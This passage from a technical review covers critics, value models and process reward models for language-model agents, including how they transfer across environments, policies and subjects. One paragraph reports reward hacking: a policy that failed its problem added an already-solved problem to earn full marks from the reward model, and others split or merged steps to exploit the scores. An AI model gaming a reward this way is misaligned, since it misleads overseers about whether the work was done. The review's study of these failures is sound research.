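- one pretrained on a single other environment, with results averaged over the possible sources;
- one trained only on the target.

The researchers then trained each critic on 0, 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 projects from the target environment and had it make forecasts for 50 other projects with different tasks. They repeated this with five different splits of the projects. They measured the root mean squared error of the forecasts within each project and averaged it over projects.

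The critic pretrained on three environments had the lowest average error with every amount of target training, including none. After training on five target projects, its error was 0.053 lower than that of the critic trained only on the target, or about half the distance between neighbouring labels. It did not fall behind as target training increased, unlike the robot critics that lost their early lead. However, the robot experiment measured task success, whereas this one measures only forecast accuracy.

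If each environment supplied a similar number of projects, the critic with three sources had about three times as much source data as the critic with one, so its advantage may come from the amount of data rather than its variety. The reported errors are averages over the four targets, which could hide a target where pretraining didn't help.

Part of the gain may also come from simple regularities, such as slower progress late in a project. A baseline that received only the current quality and the number of decisions left would show how much the rest of the text contributes. None of the five critic designs compared in the study is such a baseline.

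### Better forecasts and better decisions

The critic estimates the value of the current situation, not of a particular work order, so it can't be used to choose the next investigation. It affects decisions only through its role in training the actor, as in other actor-critic methods.

Samanta and colleagues trained policies with several kinds of critic. In their main method, MIRA-AC, a single network is both actor and critic and starts from the pretrained critic, so value pretraining also changes the policy directly. These are the numbers of BNLearn tasks, out of 100, in which the agent recovered the causal graph exactly:

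| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 76 |
| On BNLearn, separate critic with a forecast at every token | 63 |
| On BNLearn, separate critic that outputs one number per decision | 84 |
| On BNLearn, separate critic that uses label probabilities | 76 |
| On BNLearn, MIRA-AC | 48 |
| On the other three environments, MIRA-AC | 84 |

The critic that uses label probabilities had the lowest average forecast error of the five designs, but on BNLearn it produced a policy no better than the untrained one. A less accurate design raised the number of solved tasks there to 84. In the other three environments, the label-probability critic produced a better policy than that design did. MIRA-AC did worst when it trained on BNLearn, even though its critic had been pretrained on BNLearn too.

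The last row suggests that what the policy learned in three environments helped in a fourth. But this policy started from a critic pretrained on all four environments, including BNLearn, so the result isn't a fully held-out test. The researchers acknowledge this and leave to future work a test that excludes the target environment from both stages of training.

If the runs are independent, the gain from 76 to 84 is only about 1.4 standard errors, while the drop to 48 is more than four. Each row comes from a single training run, so repeating the training could change the ranking.

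### What still has to match

**How progress is measured.** If a formula's error falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its quality rises by 0.125 on the logarithmic scale, given the same initial error and limit as before. If the target were the plain share of the initial error removed, the gain would be only 0.0099, and a critic that had learned the logarithmic scale would forecast almost 13 times the actual gain. Describing the scale in the question might prevent this, but the experiments don't include a changed scale.

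Progress on the training measure must also reflect the real goal. In one task about reaction rates, the trained agent reduced its validation error by a factor of more than 1,100, but its formula scored 0 in the final hidden evaluation, while the untrained agent's formula scored 0.9998. A critic that perfectly forecast the trained agent's progress could still have encouraged the wrong choice.

The critic receives the number of decisions left, but every environment had the same limit of 20 decisions, so the results don't show whether the forecasts would hold for much longer projects. The amount of evidence a decision yields also differs between environments. Physics Discovery allows 15 rounds of experiments in total, while BNLearn allows as many interventions as there are variables.

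**The policy that continues the work.** As with any value function, the forecast depends on the policy that acts next, which here includes the executor. From the same text before the decision, a better executor could complete an investigation that a weaker one would fail. The standard question to the critic doesn't describe the agent's abilities.

### Forecasts for a different language model

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, show how much a forecaster needs to know about the policy. They trained a critic with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a model of the same size would solve a maths problem, given its partial solution. The critic reasons in words before giving a score from 0 to 10. They also put the same question to GPT-5, a much stronger general model that they hadn't trained for this task. These are the mean squared errors:

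| Forecaster | Told the model's size and average success | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Trained critic | 0.051 | 0.058 |

A critic that is good at maths therefore still needs experience with the model whose success it has to predict. Even the trained critic wasn't reliable at choosing actions. It picked the best of eight possible next steps 33 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for a random choice.

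Another way to handle new policies is to give the critic a record of the policy's past results. The critic in *$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) receives 256 earlier questions with the policy's results and predicts its success on a new question, without further training for each policy. One test, on a single family of policies, compared this critic with an ordinary value model on questions neither had trained on. The *$V_0$* critic ranked a question the policy could solve above one it couldn't 71 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary model and 50 percent expected by chance.

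During development, the researchers found that such a critic can learn which policies are strong and ignore the question. To counter this, they also train it to rank questions for the same policy. The method forecasts only from the initial question, so it doesn't show whether a record of past results would help a critic judge half-finished work.

### Step scores that are really values

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's reasoning. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes the score as the likelihood that the step is correct, given the steps before it. This score differs from the output of a value function. A correct first step in a very hard proof should get a high score, but its value is low if the language model can't finish the proof.

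Many developers create training labels for a reward model by having a language model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. These labels measure the value of the step for that language model, so the resulting reward model is a value function. Like other value functions, it can be wrong for a new policy.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. Let $r$ be the score, $q_1$ the success rate of the model that produced the labels, and $q_2$ that of the model now using the scores:

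$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

Suppose the score is 0.8, the first model's success rate is 0.7, and the second model's is 0.4. The total error for the second model is then 0.4. Better training on the old labels could remove 0.1 of it, but the other 0.3 comes from the change of policy.

In tests on maths problems with images, scores for the original policy had errors centred on zero for familiar types of problem and much larger errors for a type left out of training. For a weaker policy, the scores were too high on average even for familiar problems, and more so for unfamiliar ones. The proposed remedy combines several scoring networks and gives more weight to the lower scores. This requires no data from the new policy, but it would adjust the scores in the wrong direction if the new policy were stronger than the original.

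In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) had already found that step scores were too optimistic, especially for weaker models and for harder problems outside the training distribution. Such errors may leave the ranking intact, but they matter when the score determines how many solutions to try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 but the score is 0.5. A 95 percent chance of at least one correct solution requires 29 attempts. Someone relying on the score would make only five, which give a 41 percent chance.

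Park and colleagues correct the scores through source-augmented transfer, sampling continuations from the new model and retraining the last layer on how often those continuations succeed.

### Moving to new subjects

Shan and colleagues also tested their maths critics on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The critic that reasons before scoring had a mean squared error of 0.030, compared with 0.058 for one that outputs a number directly. Their errors were higher on the type of maths problem they were trained on, at 0.053 and 0.067. The lower errors on GPQA may not reflect a better understanding of science than of maths, because error also depends on how much success rates vary between questions. Without a critic trained on GPQA for comparison, it is also unclear how much the change of subject reduced accuracy.

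Reward models that judge whether steps are correct can fail badly in new subjects. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that a model trained on maths accurately judged 71 percent of correct maths solutions and 46 percent of flawed ones. In biology, it accepted 86 percent of correct solutions but caught only 13 percent of flawed ones. As with the value models in *RoboValue*, testing only on successes would have hidden this weakness.

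### Rewards and advice are different uses

An error in the critic's forecast makes learning noisier but doesn't change the goal if the forecast serves only as a baseline for the actual return. When a step score is used as the reward, however, the policy can learn to exploit errors in the score. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a policy that failed to solve its problem, then added a different problem that was already solved, and received full marks from the reward model. Other policies learned to split their answers into more steps or to put everything into a single step.

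Some "critics" give written advice instead of a score. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained one by rewarding it when the agent it advised succeeded. During training, it advised a single small model on questions that require several facts. When the relevant passages were supplied, its advice raised the success of three other models by 9 to 13 percentage points without further training. When the agents had to search Wikipedia, a separately trained adviser raised success by 1 to 6 points.

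On a new web-search task, the first adviser lowered one model's success rate from 48.8 to 44.5 percent, a drop of only about 1.2 standard errors. Agent-RRM, a reward model that writes critiques, failed much more clearly in simulated airline customer service. It lowered the success rate of the stronger of two agents from 74.4 to 49.4 percent, while the weaker agent's went from 31.3 to 33.8 percent. Neither system forecasts the remaining return, so these results are about whether advice transfers.
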